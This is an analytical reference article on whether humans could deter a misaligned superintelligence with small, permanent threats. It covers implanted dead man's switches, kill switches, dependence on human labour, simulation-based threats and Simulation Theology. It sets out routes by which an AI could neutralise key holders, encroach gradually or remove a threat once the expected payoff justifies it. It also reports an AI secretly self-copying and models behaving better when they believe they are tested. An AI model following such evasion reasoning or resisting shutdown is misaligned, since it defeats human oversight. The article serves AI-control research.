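# Deterring a Superintelligent AI with Small, Permanent Threats

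## What it means to deter an AI that is stronger than us

Deterrence means keeping an agent from doing something by making it expect to lose more than it gains. States deter one another this way, and shopkeepers deter thieves by prosecuting them. A few writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether humanity could deter an AI far more capable than itself, one that could take over the planet. Humans would hold a threat that the AI could never remove. The threatened harm would be small compared with everything the AI owned, but larger than what the AI would give up by leaving humans alone. An AI that weighed its gains and losses would therefore leave them alone.

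Parts of the idea appear in forum posts, a few papers on AI, and much older work on bargaining and war, but no standard paper sets it out. Most of the vocabulary comes from the older work, which was written mostly with nuclear-armed states in mind.

### An AI with goals of its own

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which include planning, persuasion and weapons design as well as mathematics. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the word in this sense. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) quotes a similar, older definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom: an entity "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

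An AI is misaligned when its goals conflict with what humans want, even if it doesn't hate anyone. Saying that an AI "wants" an outcome means only that its decisions steer towards that outcome, whether or not the AI has feelings.

An AI with a harmless goal could still come into conflict with people. Suppose its goal is to prove as many theorems as possible. More computers would let it prove more theorems, and computers need metal, land and electricity. It can't prove theorems if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival. Most of this reasoning also applies to other open-ended goals. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "instrumental convergence" for this tendency of very different final goals to lead to the same intermediate ones. The tendency has exceptions, such as an AI that cares only about finishing one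 job this afternoon and so has little use for more resources.

An AI that wants resources and continued operation has a reason to take what humans have, but those same goals also give it something to lose. Humans could never deter an agent that didn't care about anything they could affect.

### Changing what pays

In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that an AI goes rogue when it prefers its best rogue option to its best non-rogue option. People can try to prevent this in three ways. They can change what the AI wants, so that it is less drawn to power or more averse to killing. They can limit what it can do, so that attempts at takeover fail. Or they can leave its wants and abilities alone and change its incentives, by making cooperation better for it or defiance worse. Deterrence belongs to this last approach.

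Deterrence would hardly be worth considering if we could rely on controlling the AI's motives or blocking its routes to power. Carlsmith thinks that by the time anyone builds a full superintelligence, a mature science of controlling AI motives will probably be necessary, and that deterrence matters mainly if that science has failed or never arrived. Blocking is difficult because the AI could use what he calls superhuman strategies, which are routes to power that humans could not have thought of beforehand or would not recognise while the AI was following them. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that strict containment is impossible in principle. They imagine a program that runs an arbitrary computation and harms humans only if the computation finishes. A checker that could always tell whether such a program is harmful could also tell whether any computation ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved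 that no algorithm can do that. But the proof concerns a checker that must work for every possible program, so it leaves open whether people could contain one particular AI. Carlsmith's practical obstacle seems more relevant to a real attempt at containment.

The idea of deterring an AI descends from what Bostrom's book calls incentive methods, which, in the summary by Alfonseca and colleagues, make the AI depend on a reward mechanism that humans control. Bostrom classes them as capability control, along with physical confinement, although they change what the AI has reason to do, not what it is able to do. Their known weaknesses are that the AI may not trust humans to deliver the reward, or may worry that the operator will fail to notice that it has earned it. Carlsmith reports the more basic problem that a sufficiently dominant AI could be surer of getting the reward by taking control and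 giving it to itself.

An AI can get a reward by seizing the mechanism that delivers it, but to escape a penalty after taking over the world, it must also dismantle whatever delivers the penalty. When Carlsmith writes about deterring AIs, he mostly means punishing failed takeover attempts. A small permanent threat is more ambitious because the penalty would have to continue after the AI had won.

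Carlsmith opposes threatening AIs. He uses the word only for acts that people carry out solely or mainly because the AI dislikes them, in the hope of influencing it, so retraining a badly behaved model does not necessarily count. His moral objection is that the AIs may be beings whose welfare matters, and humans would have created them and then threatened them without giving them a way out. His prudential objection is that a threat commits someone to making things worse by another agent's standards even when doing so serves no further purpose. He thinks conflicts built on such commitments are about the worst way the future could go. A small harm would do less damage than a large one if humans carried out the threat, but Carlsmith also worries about being the first to bring threats into the relationship, and making the harm smaller does not address that worry.

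### Denial and punishment

The military literature distinguishes two kinds of deterrence, which Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, summarises in "Understanding Deterrence", a chapter of Osinga and Sweijs's *Deterrence in the 21st Century* (2021). Deterrence by denial makes an act infeasible or unlikely to succeed, for example by stationing enough troops on a border to defeat an invasion. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty for the act, such as economic sanctions or nuclear retaliation. *What Deters and Why* (2018), a RAND study for the US Army by Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, adds that punishment harms the aggressor even if the aggression succeeds.

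Deterring a superintelligence by denial would mean blocking its options, which humans probably could not do. That leaves punishment, which Mazarr reports most of the classic studies rate as less reliable than denial. An attacker can see troops in its path, but a threat to retaliate works only if the attacker believes the defender will carry it out.

Weaker parties have nonetheless deterred stronger ones. During much of the Cold War, the armies of NATO, the Western alliance, were weaker than the Soviet ones, and the strategist Glenn Snyder wrote in 1959 that American forces in Europe could not hold any territory if the Soviets used full force to take it. Those forces still helped deter an attack, because they ruled out a quick victory with few losses and made a wider war more likely. The comparison makes the AI proposal look somewhat stronger than it is, because the American troops were backed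 by bombers with nuclear weapons, which threatened much more than a small harm.

Deterrence suits a weak party in one respect, because a deterrent threat can be passive. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes, points out that the defender can set up a tripwire and then wait, with no time limit, for the opponent to decide. Compellence, which means forcing an opponent to do something, is usually harder to arrange. The case for small threats covers deterrent demands such as "Leave us alone", but not compellent ones such as "Hand over half your computers".

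Deterrence already has one well-known use in AI policy. In the scheme that Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects if a project looks like a bid for dominance. That scheme aims to deter governments, whereas the small, permanent threat has to deter a superintelligence that already exists.

### What has to hold for a threat to work

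Mazarr finds, across hundreds of studies, that deterrence depends on how strongly the target wants to act, how clear the defender is about what it forbids and how it will respond, and whether the target believes the defender is able and willing to respond. The economist Thomas Schelling had already insisted that the target also needs assurance that it will escape harm if it complies.

It is hard to state clearly what the AI must not do. Mazarr partly blames vague American signals for the invasions of South Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1990. "Leave humans alone" is vaguer than those signals, since it leaves unclear whether the AI may cover a desert with solar panels or shade a farm. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, lists conditions for testing the sabotage scheme between states, and some of these apply with more force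 here. The defender must be able to monitor the forbidden line, and the target must have no way of doing the unwanted thing without crossing it. The paper also warns of "salami slicing", a series of encroachments each too minor to justify the response. An AI could do this by taking slightly more of the Earth every decade, and humans or their devices would have to decide when to respond.

A threat is credible if the target expects the other side to carry it out. That depends on willingness as well as ability, and defenders often have good reason to back down when the time comes. Schelling's answer, in Mazarr's account, was that a defender should show it has no choice but to react. The extreme version is a dead man's switch, a device that acts automatically when its holder dies or stops responding. An AI could work out that revenge would do nothing for humans who were already dead, so it might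 not expect retaliation. A dead man's switch avoids this problem because nobody has to decide to retaliate, but it brings a risk of accidents.

Deterrence depends on what the target believes, even if the belief is false. It failed against Japan in 1941 after the country's leaders convinced themselves that they could win a war against the United States. A superintelligence would presumably be less prone to wishful thinking, and Carlsmith generally assumes that advanced AIs will have highly accurate beliefs. This would remove one common cause of failure, but it would also make bluffing close to useless.

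Deterrence also requires an assurance that the AI will be spared if it complies, a condition people often forget. Compliance means doing what the threat demands, and defiance means doing the forbidden thing while the threat still stands. Schelling argues in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), that a threat of pain for defiance works only with a promise, perhaps unspoken, about what follows compliance. If the AI expects humans to strike anyway or make more demands later, it gains nothing by complying. Bargaining theorists speak of a commitment problem when a bargain fails because one side will later have reason to break it, and here both sides could have such a reason.

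Some evidence suggests that assurance matters in practice. Mazarr and colleagues coded 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States led an effort to protect another country from attack, and studied four in depth. They found that opportunism was a less common cause of aggression than desperation, and that leaving an adversary no way out weakened deterrence. These cases involved governments, whose leaders had domestic rivals and wounded pride, so the numbers apply only loosely to an AI. The reasoning applies better, because an AI that expects humans to shut it down at the first opportunity has little to lose by attacking, whatever its psychology.

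The last two conditions on MIRI's checklist are that the harm must outweigh the target's net gain from the forbidden act and that the target must respond to incentives. Most objections to deterring a superintelligence start from the size of that gain, which seems to be the whole world. Defenders of small threats reply that an AI that can use the rest of the universe gains very little by also taking the humans' share.

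### A conditional threat and an unconditional harm

If a landlord keeps a tenant's deposit only when the flat comes back damaged, the tenant has a reason to look after the flat. This is a conditional threat, a harm that follows only if the agent does the forbidden thing. If the landlord keeps every deposit regardless, the harm is unconditional. The tenant loses the same amount whatever he does, so losing the deposit gives him no reason to look after the flat.

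The threat of harm deters an AI only if the harm depends on what the AI does. Unconditional harm may even backfire, because if humans steadily harmed an AI just by existing, it would have a reason to get rid of them. Mazarr notes a similar problem among states, where a rival that comes to see threats as general hostility may stop connecting them with any particular act.

A harm can be a single blow or persistent, meaning that it recurs in every period, and either kind can be conditional or unconditional. The weight of a persistent harm depends partly on the AI's discount factor, a number below one that measures how much an agent values the next period compared with this one. A threat can remain in place permanently without the harm ever happening, as long as the AI keeps complying.

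### The idea in its strongest form

Humans would not have to be able to defeat a superintelligence to deter it. In its strongest form, the argument requires only that the threatened harm be worse for the AI than sparing humans would be. Sparing them means giving up the land, matter and energy they use, and having to work around them. That could be a considerable sacrifice for an AI confined to Earth, but it might be tiny for one that can use the whole solar system, in which case the threat of a tiny harm would be enough.

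Schelling described the same situation among states. The Isegoria blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints his observation that Germany, Italy and Japan could no longer win the Second World War once it had turned against them, but could still increase the Allies' losses, which gave both sides something to negotiate over. His preface, excerpted in Isegoria's *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026), explains that a weak party can have such power because destroying is easier than creating. A house that took years of labour can burn down in an hour. It is less obvious that this still holds when the house belongs to a superintelligence that can rebuild quickly and prevent fires.

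In the book's next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling borrows an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. An anarchist chemist walks around London with explosives in his jacket and his hand on the detonator. He could never defeat the police, but they leave him alone because they believe he would blow himself up along with anyone who tried to arrest him. They could still shoot him from a distance, but he is sure they will not, partly because it would offend bourgeois morality. His safety therefore depends on the scruples of the police as well as on his bomb. A misaligned AI might have no such scruples. Besides complying with a threat or defying it, the AI would always be looking for a third option, removing the threat by disarming, blocking or outgrowing it.

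## The threats that have been proposed and why they are supposed to last

Anyone who wants to deter a superintelligence with a threat has to explain why the AI couldn't remove it. Most proposals are sketches in short forum posts, without designs or cost estimates. Some would hide the weapon or spread it among many holders, and one would keep the AI dependent on human labour. Others rely on a punishment from another star system or from outside the universe, where nothing on Earth could reach it.

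### Switches inside people

Under the stochastic dead man's switch proposal, randomly chosen people would have switches placed inside their bodies before any superintelligence exists. If a carrier died in a way that is improbable in ordinary life but likely during an AI takeover, the switch would trigger nuclear bombs, devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, or anything else that caused enough havoc. Humans would tell the AI that the carriers exist, though presumably not who they are.

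The AI would lose machines and power supplies, and people near the explosions would die. The proposer doesn't put a figure on the damage, but requires it to exceed the resources the AI would use to keep everyone alive and happy. The loss might be small to an AI with plans to colonise space, but the AI might still prefer to avoid it if looking after humans took even fewer resources.

The threat is supposed to last because the switches are handed out before the AI arrives, so it can't see who receives them. It can't test its guesses by killing suspects, because a suspicious death sets off the bombs. If it becomes capable enough, it might find and disarm the switches some other way. But the threat would run out even if the AI never looked for the switches. The original carriers would all die of old age within about a century, and humans would have to choose and equip their successors while the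 AI watched.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter on controlling an AI, brings up the doomsday machine in the film *Dr Strangelove* and remarks that people have seldom discussed automatic self-destruction as a means of control. The machine in the film deters nobody because the Soviets have built it but not yet announced it. Implanted switches would present a harder problem, because humans would have to convince the AI that the switches exist without letting it learn where they are.

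A device that reacts to unusual deaths might also react to an earthquake, an epidemic or an ordinary war. To prevent this, it could wait until many unrelated carriers have died within a short time. If it waited until a third of them had died in one day, no natural disaster in recorded history would have set it off. But the AI could then kill nearly a third of humanity without setting it off, and do so again later, which is the salami slicing that MIRI warns about in the case of states.

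The switches also detect only deaths, but the proposer wants humans alive and happy. An AI could confine everyone to small rooms for life without setting off any bombs. "Keep us happy" is also a compellent demand, which makes it harder to enforce than "leave us alone".

A looser version of the idea does not specify a device. Humanity would announce to every future AI that if it decides to exterminate humans, humans will make something it badly wants physically impossible, or ensure that it can't prevent something it badly wants to avoid. The AI's potential loss must be so much larger than its gain from extermination that even a small chance of that loss makes extermination a poor choice. The threatened harm is therefore large and unlikely, whereas in the usual proposal it is small and certain. An AI that weighs expected losses might still treat the two alike.

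Nobody has said what would make the loss unavoidable, except that it would probably take a construction of some kind. The threat also has to work on AIs whose goals are still unknown. An AI that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to explore other planets have different things to lose. According to instrumental convergence, both would need energy and computers and would prefer to keep operating. A threat could reasonably rely on these shared needs, but it would then be limited to power supplies and hardware, which an AI would have strong reason to guard.

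### Kill switches and human hands

A kill switch is a less destructive way of threatening the same hardware. In one proposal's scenario, a company lets its newest model run its own research, and the model concludes that it has no interest in obeying and secretly copies itself across the internet. The company could have prepared by limiting how many steps the model took without human approval, and by installing an automatic cut-off for programs that use too much computing power and remote switches for entire data centres. Developers, executives, board members and several political leaders would each be able to shut the system down.

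Anyone holding a kill switch could use it if they judged that the AI, or the company running it, had broken the safety rules. The AI would stop running and the company would lose its business. This is the largest possible loss for an AI that exists only in the data centres the switches cut off, so a kill switch is a small threat only if people use it sparingly, for instance by cutting off one data centre for a day. The threat lasts as long as the AI can't disable the switches or win over everyone who holds one. The proposer concedes that a superintelligence could probably stop anyone from using a switch, and recommends kill switches against an AI of roughly human ability.

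The switches would also give people leverage over one another. A board member could threaten to close a company's services until it met a safety standard. The American and Chinese governments could each hold a switch for the other country's laboratories, with an international agency checking that both worked. This resembles the sabotage scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, except that each government would give its rival the means in advance. Leverage over a company looks more plausible than leverage over an AI, because a company can't copy itself onto the internet to escape a shutdown.

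Spreading the switches among more people makes them harder to remove but easier to misuse. If any one of ten holders can shut the AI down, it has to neutralise all ten to prevent a shutdown. But one of them might panic and shut it down while it is behaving well, which weakens its reason to comply. Requiring six holders to act together would make a mistaken shutdown less likely, but the AI would then need to neutralise only five. In general, if *k* out of *n* holders must agree, the AI has to neutralise *n* − *k* + 1 of them.

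*Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify the claim that an AI system is safe, distinguishes between control arguments and incentive arguments. In a control argument, developers claim they would almost certainly catch the AI misbehaving. In an incentive argument, they claim only that the chance of catching it is high enough to deter it, given what it probably wants. The paper rates incentive arguments as weak to moderate at best, partly because many rest on assumptions about the AI's motives, and adds that sufficiently superhuman systems could probably subvert the incentives. On that view, a kill switch controlled by humans would do little to deter a superintelligence.

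Another proposal is to prolong AI's dependence on humans. If humanity vanished tomorrow, the power stations would eventually fail, and the data centres with them. Humans would not have to trigger this threat, because the AI could not run without them. To preserve it, governments and companies would delay handing critical infrastructure to AI, keep control of the supply of AI chips, and perhaps design data centres that work only with regular human intervention. The proposer compares the result to holding a grenade without a safety pin, since neither side can harm the other and survive.

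An AI that depends on human labour is harmed when people die or stop working. Early on, it would lose everything, though perhaps slowly. Nuclear deterrence relies on someone deciding to retaliate, and that person might lose their nerve or misread a radar screen. Dependence on labour avoids both dangers because no one has to make that decision. The threat is also easier to believe, because the AI can check for itself how often its cooling pumps need a human mechanic.

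But an AI that needs mechanics has a reason to protect only as many as it needs, and it could make them work under guard. In the discussion of *one does not simply replace the humans*, a forum post on how much AI depends on people, one reader thinks a sudden and total takeover is unlikely for some time but finds little reassurance in that, since humans "could simply spend a while disempowered before dying". The same reader notes sarcastically that people are already trying to build AIs that run on their own.

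Workers whom the AI can't replace can at least strike or work badly, and a slow takeover gives them more time to do so than a sudden one. This seems to me the soundest of the physical proposals for as long as the AI needs those workers, because it doesn't require a weapon or a bluff.

 It isn't permanent, though, and the proposer accepts that the link breaks once an AI controls enough infrastructure and robots to manage alone.

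### Punishment by aliens or a god

A threat might last longer if the AI could never reach the party that carries it out. The person who proposed the implanted switches also suggests that, if an AI turns against humanity, people should broadcast a message into deep space asking other civilisations to destroy any intelligence they meet spreading from Earth. Because nothing travels faster than light, the AI could not call the message back, and it would face a slightly higher risk of being destroyed for as long as it existed. The proposer puts the chance that anyone is listening and would act at a tiny fraction of one per cent, but an AI with an enormous future to lose might still care.

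Once the message has been sent, it gives the AI no further reason to comply, because the AI faces the added risk whether it spares humans or kills them. Only the threat of sending the message can deter the AI, and that threat lasts no longer than the transmitters, which the AI can destroy.

The best repair is for the message to ask the aliens to attack only if the intelligence they meet has killed or enslaved its makers. The AI would then have a reason to keep humans alive and free even after the broadcast. But it could send messages of its own. If the nearest listeners live 500 light years away, they could not strike Earth until at least 1,000 years after the broadcast, and a denial sent a week later would reach them a week after the original message. They would have two contradictory messages from the same planet and no obvious way to choose between them. A civilisation that feared expanding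 AIs might also attack without being asked, in which case the message would add little to the danger the AI already faced.

The same proposer also appeals to divine punishment. Even a superintelligence could not prove that no being outside the physical world controls everything within it. Humans would try to persuade the AI that such a being, if it exists, is more likely to punish an AI that treats humans badly. The punishment could be arbitrarily large, and the AI could not disarm an all-powerful god. The argument follows Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century case for living as a believer because the possible loss from unbelief is so great.

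An unseen judge might just as well punish the opposite conduct. A god, for example, might regard humans as a stage on the way to better minds and punish an AI that wastes resources on them. If the two possibilities are equally likely and the penalties equally severe, the threats give the AI no reason to prefer either course.

The proposer offers two reasons why the two probabilities might not cancel. Humans came first and created the AI, so a parental sort of god would probably favour them. Humans also arose through apparently random evolution, which leaves more room for divine intervention than engineering does. Neither reason is strong, since a god who can act through mutations can presumably act through programmers. Still, when the penalty is enormous, even a slight difference between the probabilities can determine the AI's choice. That helps the argument formally, but it makes the AI's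 treatment of humanity depend on probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate.

### An AI that might be in a simulation

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a more concrete version of the unseen judge, called anthropic capture. "Anthropic" here refers to reasoning about which observer one might be, not to the company. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 13*, an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward. The simulators can switch it off or deny it what it wants, and it can't attack them from inside the simulation.

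A blogger had already proposed something similar in 2007, a promise that people could make immediately. Suppose a rogue AI's only goal is to finish a long calculation, and it plans to turn the Earth into computers to do so. Humans announce in advance that, if they build a friendly AI first, they will ask it to simulate the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals and observations. They will switch the simulated AI off before it finishes if it tries to destroy humanity, and otherwise let it complete the calculation. A real rogue AI that has read the announcement can't be sure that it isn't the simulated one.

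Let *a* be the AI's chance of finishing if it is real and takes the Earth, *b* its chance if it leaves humans alone, and *s* the probability it gives to being in such a simulation. Taking the Earth works only if the AI is real, so the chance of success is *a*(1 − *s*). Leaving humans alone works with probability *b* whether or not the AI is real. The AI should leave humans alone if *b* is greater than *a*(1 − *s*). If taking the Earth would raise its chance from 95 to 99 per cent, a probability of simulation just above 4 per cent is enough to deter it. If the gain were only a tenth of a percentage point, about 0.1 per cent would be enough.

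Only the simulated AI suffers the harm, but the threat works because the real AI can't tell which one it is. The philosopher Adam Elga had examined a human version in "Defeating Dr. Evil" (2004), in which a villain learns that someone has made a duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. According to the blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Elga concludes that a rational villain should give in, but is "not entirely comfortable" with that. The blogger suspects that Elga himself would not give in.

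A superintelligence might be able to tell a simulation from the real world. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) partly answers this objection. A computer program runs much the same whether its inputs come from the world or from another program, so indistinguishable simulations are certainly possible for at least some AI agents. An agent could know that people run such simulations and still not know whether it was in one. But this may apply only to agents like share-trading software, and fooling a superintelligence that can run physics experiments would take far more work. On the other hand, an AI that had never seen the real world would not know how much detail to expect.

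The opposite judge is a more concrete possibility here, because AIs could run simulations too. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper on the risks of AIs that make predictions, raises the possibility that a malign superintelligence will simulate a predictor many times to influence what it predicts. *Safety Cases* describes a similar scenario in which a misaligned AI tells an assistant AI that it will simulate millions of copies of it and punish those that disobey. An AI that yields to threats from human simulators might therefore yield to hostile ones as well.

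Humans can reply that their promise is public and specific, which gives the AI some reason to expect their simulations. The AI would still have to estimate who runs more simulations of it. People can keep the promise only in futures where they retain control, and hostile AIs would have the computers in the other futures. If humanity usually loses, hostile AIs could easily run more simulations than humans do.

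The blogger also lists ways an AI could be "deterrence-proof". It might destroy the world before it considers the question. Its programmers, sure that their own world is real, might build that assumption into it. Its goals might concern only things outside any simulation, or include a rule against yielding to manipulation. It might create many simulated copies of itself, presumably so that it could regard itself as one of them rather than as a prisoner of humans. The blogger thinks the chance of success is small but large enough to justify trying, given the stakes.

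Perhaps people could make an AI more receptive to the threat that simulators are watching it and could switch it off. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, suggests that even a superintelligence could have lasting flaws in how it makes decisions. He counts a flaw as an Achilles heel if designers can implant it, it persists, and it causes failures in unusual situations but does little damage in ordinary ones. A belief in watchful simulators might meet most of these conditions, but it may well not persist. If the AI begins a takeover and nobody switches it off, it has evidence that it is not in a simulation, or that its simulators don't mind, so the belief could weaken just when humans most need it.

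### Simulation Theology

*A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) is the fullest attempt to make such a belief last. Habdank starts from evidence that AI models behave better when they think they are being tested. In one set of stress tests that he cites, Anthropic's model Claude misbehaved less when it stated that the situation was a test than when it stated that the situation was real. He proposes a constructed worldview, which he calls Simulation Theology, meant to make an AI believe that it is always under observation and to give it its own reasons to protect people.

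In this worldview, our universe is a simulation for training minds, much as engineers train robots in virtual worlds before giving them physical bodies. Its creator, the Higher-Level Optimizer, uses each human life as one training episode to improve a model of human intelligence, which will eventually do useful work outside the simulation. Habdank assumes a training method that learns only from the actions of the network being trained, so an AI's actions can't replace human ones. If an AI controls people, their actions reflect the AI's choices and spoil the data, and if it makes their lives alike, the network learns little from them.

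The AI's survival then depends on humans. If they die out or stop producing useful experience, the optimizer has no reason to keep running the simulation and may end it, along with the AI. The AI can't expect a rescue, because the purpose of the training process is to collect human experience, which doesn't require extracting an AI. It also can't hide its plans, since the optimizer has access to the entire present state of the simulation. The optimizer can stop a harmful plan without ending the world by slightly changing probabilities or overriding physical laws.

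An obvious problem for this account is that wars and famines have killed millions and the world still exists. Habdank answers that the optimizer tolerates some harm as long as the simulation yields useful training. The limit of its tolerance depends on an objective that nobody inside the simulation can observe and that the optimizer may revise, so the AI has no grounds for thinking that any particular harm is below the limit. Since a mistake could end the world on which the AI's existence depends, it should do no harm at all.

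In Habdank's formula for the deterrent part of Simulation Theology, an AI's plan is irrational if *pqL* > *G*, where *p* is the probability the AI gives to Simulation Theology, *q* is the probability that the plan would trigger an intervention or the end of the simulation, *L* is the value the AI places on the simulation continuing, and *G* is what it expects to gain from the plan. With *p* at 1% and *q* at 10%, the AI should hold back if it values the simulation continuing more than a thousand times as much as the gain. That may be a modest requirement if it would gain only the small share of resources that humans use.

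He adds that the AI can't use the formula to calculate the expected loss from causing a harm, because it can't see the threshold and so has no sound estimate of *q*. This is the weakest step in the argument, since an AI can estimate a quantity without observing it, and history suggests that *q* is low for familiar kinds of harm. A defender could answer that history is biased evidence. Nobody can look back on a simulation that has ended, so history would suggest a low *q* even if the threshold were close. The argument is more convincing for extermination, which has no precedent and would destroy the supposed purpose of the world, than for the theft of a field. Unlike a published threshold, though, a hidden one would prevent an AI engaged in salami slicing from calculating how far it could safely go.

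Habdank recognizes that simulators need not care about humanity. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's view that people who might be living in a simulation should, other things equal, live more for today, try to be entertaining and care less about others. Simulation Theology avoids this conclusion by specifying the simulation's purpose. But Habdank says he chose that purpose because it gives an AI a selfish reason not to harm humans, not because robotics or anything else shows it to be true. An AI could therefore imagine an optimizer with different preferences.

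He also insists on telling the AI that people constructed the worldview and that its central premise remains open. This honesty is defensible, and he points out that the formula needs only some credence, not certainty. But an AI that knows people designed a belief to restrain it has a good reason to keep its credence, *p*, low. The deterrent weakens as *p* falls and disappears if the AI doesn't believe in the optimizer at all, whereas a bomb would still go off if the AI stopped believing in it.

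Habdank mainly replies that fear should be only a backstop. He wants the AI first to share the purpose of a flourishing humanity, and he designs the worldview to contradict no known fact, so that new evidence is less likely to overturn it. He also wants developers to keep monitoring the AI and studying its internal workings. These precautions are sensible, but an AI that truly shared the purpose would not be misaligned in the relevant sense, so the threat would matter much less. Protection against an AI that doesn't share it still depends on *p*.

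Habdank proposes testing whether the worldview changes behaviour by comparing nine versions of the same model. One would receive no further training, one would receive generic safety training, and one would learn an equally elaborate cosmology unrelated to alignment. Four would each learn a single ingredient: an all-seeing observer without consequences, a threat of shutdown or punishment without an all-seeing observer, the claim that the AI's survival depends on human welfare, or a plain statement that human flourishing matters. Another would learn the resulting rules of conduct without the story behind them, and the last would learn all of Simulation Theology.

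The main measures would be how often a model acts covertly, whether it accepts shutdown, and how much its behaviour changes when it thinks nobody is watching. To test the role of *p* directly, researchers would also use training to raise and lower a model's belief in the worldview and check whether its choices change accordingly. They would begin by putting the material into a model's instructions, then fine-tune models on it, examine the models' internal workings, and finally include the material in initial training. If any simpler version did as well as the full worldview, Habdank would prefer the simpler one or reconsider the design.

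Habdank reports no results from any of these experiments, and no model trained on Simulation Theology existed when he wrote. For small permanent threats, the most informative comparison would be between the version that learns only a threat and the versions that learn no threat. He includes the threat-only version purely as a control and wants it kept mild and brief, in case the models have interests that matter morally. If his hypothesis is right, he expects the advantage of the full worldview to grow with the size of the model, but he leaves open whether that advantage would hold for a superintelligence, which might find loopholes its designers had not foreseen.

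## When a small harm is enough to change the AI's choice

Supporters of a small, permanent threat are right that the harm only has to be larger than what the AI would lose by leaving humans alone, provided the AI can only comply or defy. If the AI can also try to remove the threat, its patience and its chance of success matter as much as the size of the harm.

### A simple model

We made this model for this reference, and it leaves a lot out. Time passes in years, and complying with the threat is worth zero to the AI. If the AI defies the threat, it gets the use of land, energy and materials that humans would otherwise use, which is worth *g* to it every year, but it also suffers a harm *h* every year. Both are measured in whatever the AI cares about, such as theorems proved.

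The AI therefore gains *g* − *h* a year by defying the threat, and it does better to comply if *h* is greater than *g*. Suppose that taking everything humans have would let it prove one extra theorem a year, while the threatened harm would prevent two. Defiance would then leave it one theorem a year worse off, even if it already proves a trillion a year. So the harm can be tiny compared with what the AI already has and still decide its choice. An AI that has too much to care about one theorem more or less would ignore the harm, but it would have equally little reason to attack.

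The AI's discount factor, *d*, makes no difference so far because the gain and the harm arrive in the same years, but it matters when one of them comes all at once. A gain of 1 every year for ever, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − *d*) today. That is 100 for a patient AI with a discount factor of 0.99, and 10 for an impatient one with a discount factor of 0.9. To outweigh this gain for the patient AI, a one-time harm would have to exceed 100, whereas a recurring harm only has to exceed 1 a year. The implanted switches would cause a one-time harm, so the explosions would have to destroy more than the discounted total of everything the AI could ever save by not looking after people.

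If the gain comes all at once, as when an AI strips a city for its metal, a patient AI is easier to deter than an impatient one. A harm of 2 a year, if it recurs for ever, outweighs a single gain of up to 200 for the patient AI, but only up to 20 for the impatient one.

### How patience makes removal worth more

Now suppose that the AI can try to remove the threat. The attempt costs *R* once and works with probability *q*. If it works, the AI takes *g* every year and suffers no harm. If it fails, the AI suffers *h* every year for ever. Removal beats compliance if

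*q* · *g*/(1 − *d*) > *R* + (1 − *q*) · *h*/(1 − *d*)

The left side is the expected gain, and the right side is the loss from making the attempt plus the expected penalty for failure. With *g* = 1, *h* = 2 and *R* = 50, the left side for the patient AI (*d* = 0.99) is 100*q* and the right side is 50 + 200(1 − *q*), so removal is worthwhile once *q* exceeds 5/6, or about 83 per cent. For the impatient AI (*d* = 0.9), even certain success would bring a gain of only 10 against a loss of 50, so removal is never worthwhile.

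| Discount factor | Value today of gaining 1 every year | Cost today of suffering 2 every year | Chance of success above which removal pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | Never pays |
| 0.98 | 50 | 100 | Never pays, but breaks even if success is certain |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 | 83% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 68% |

The more patient an AI is, the worse failure is for it, but a permanent victory is also worth more and the one-off loss needed to win it matters less. *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) finds a similar effect in a model of war, where war becomes more likely as the future becomes more important, even though neither side has misjudged the other. A peaceful settlement divides what is available today but gives up the chance of a lasting advantage over the opponent, and the rewards of that advantage compound. *Conflict,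 settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment that supported a similar prediction. People in a laboratory are weak evidence about a superintelligence, but the reasoning does not depend on human psychology.

Humans could respond by threatening a larger harm. Rearranging the inequality shows how far that would help:

*q* > (*h* + *R*(1 − *d*)) / (*g* + *h*)

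With *d* at 0.99, raising *h* from 2 to 10 raises the required chance of success from 83 to about 95 per cent, and raising it to 100 makes it 99.5 per cent. For an extremely patient AI, *R* barely matters and the required chance is close to *h*/(*g* + *h*). A harm barely larger than *g* then deters plain defiance, but the AI gains by attempting removal as soon as its odds of success are better than even. To make the AI wait until it was 99 per cent sure of success, the harm would have to be 99 times *g*. That could still be small. If sparing humans takes a billionth of the AI's resources, 99 times as much is about a ten-millionth. But a harm only just larger than what the AI gives up by sparing humans is too small unless the AI is very unlikely to succeed at removal.

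Increasing *h* does not deter an AI that is certain removal will succeed. When *q* is 1, the harm drops out of the inequality, and removal is worthwhile whenever *g*/(1 − *d*) is greater than *R*. The argument for small threats therefore depends much more on the threat being unremovable than on the size of the harm.

Even then, humans have some protection because *g* is small, meaning they have little that the AI wants. If everything they had were worth only 0.1 a year to the AI, certain removal would bring the patient AI a total of 10, which is less than the loss of 50. But an AI with a discount factor above 0.998 would still accept that loss, and *q*, *R* and *g* would all change as the AI became more capable.

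The threat also has to cover tampering with the device, and someone or something has to detect it. If humans punished harm to people but not failed attempts to remove the device, the patient AI would need only a 50 per cent chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile.
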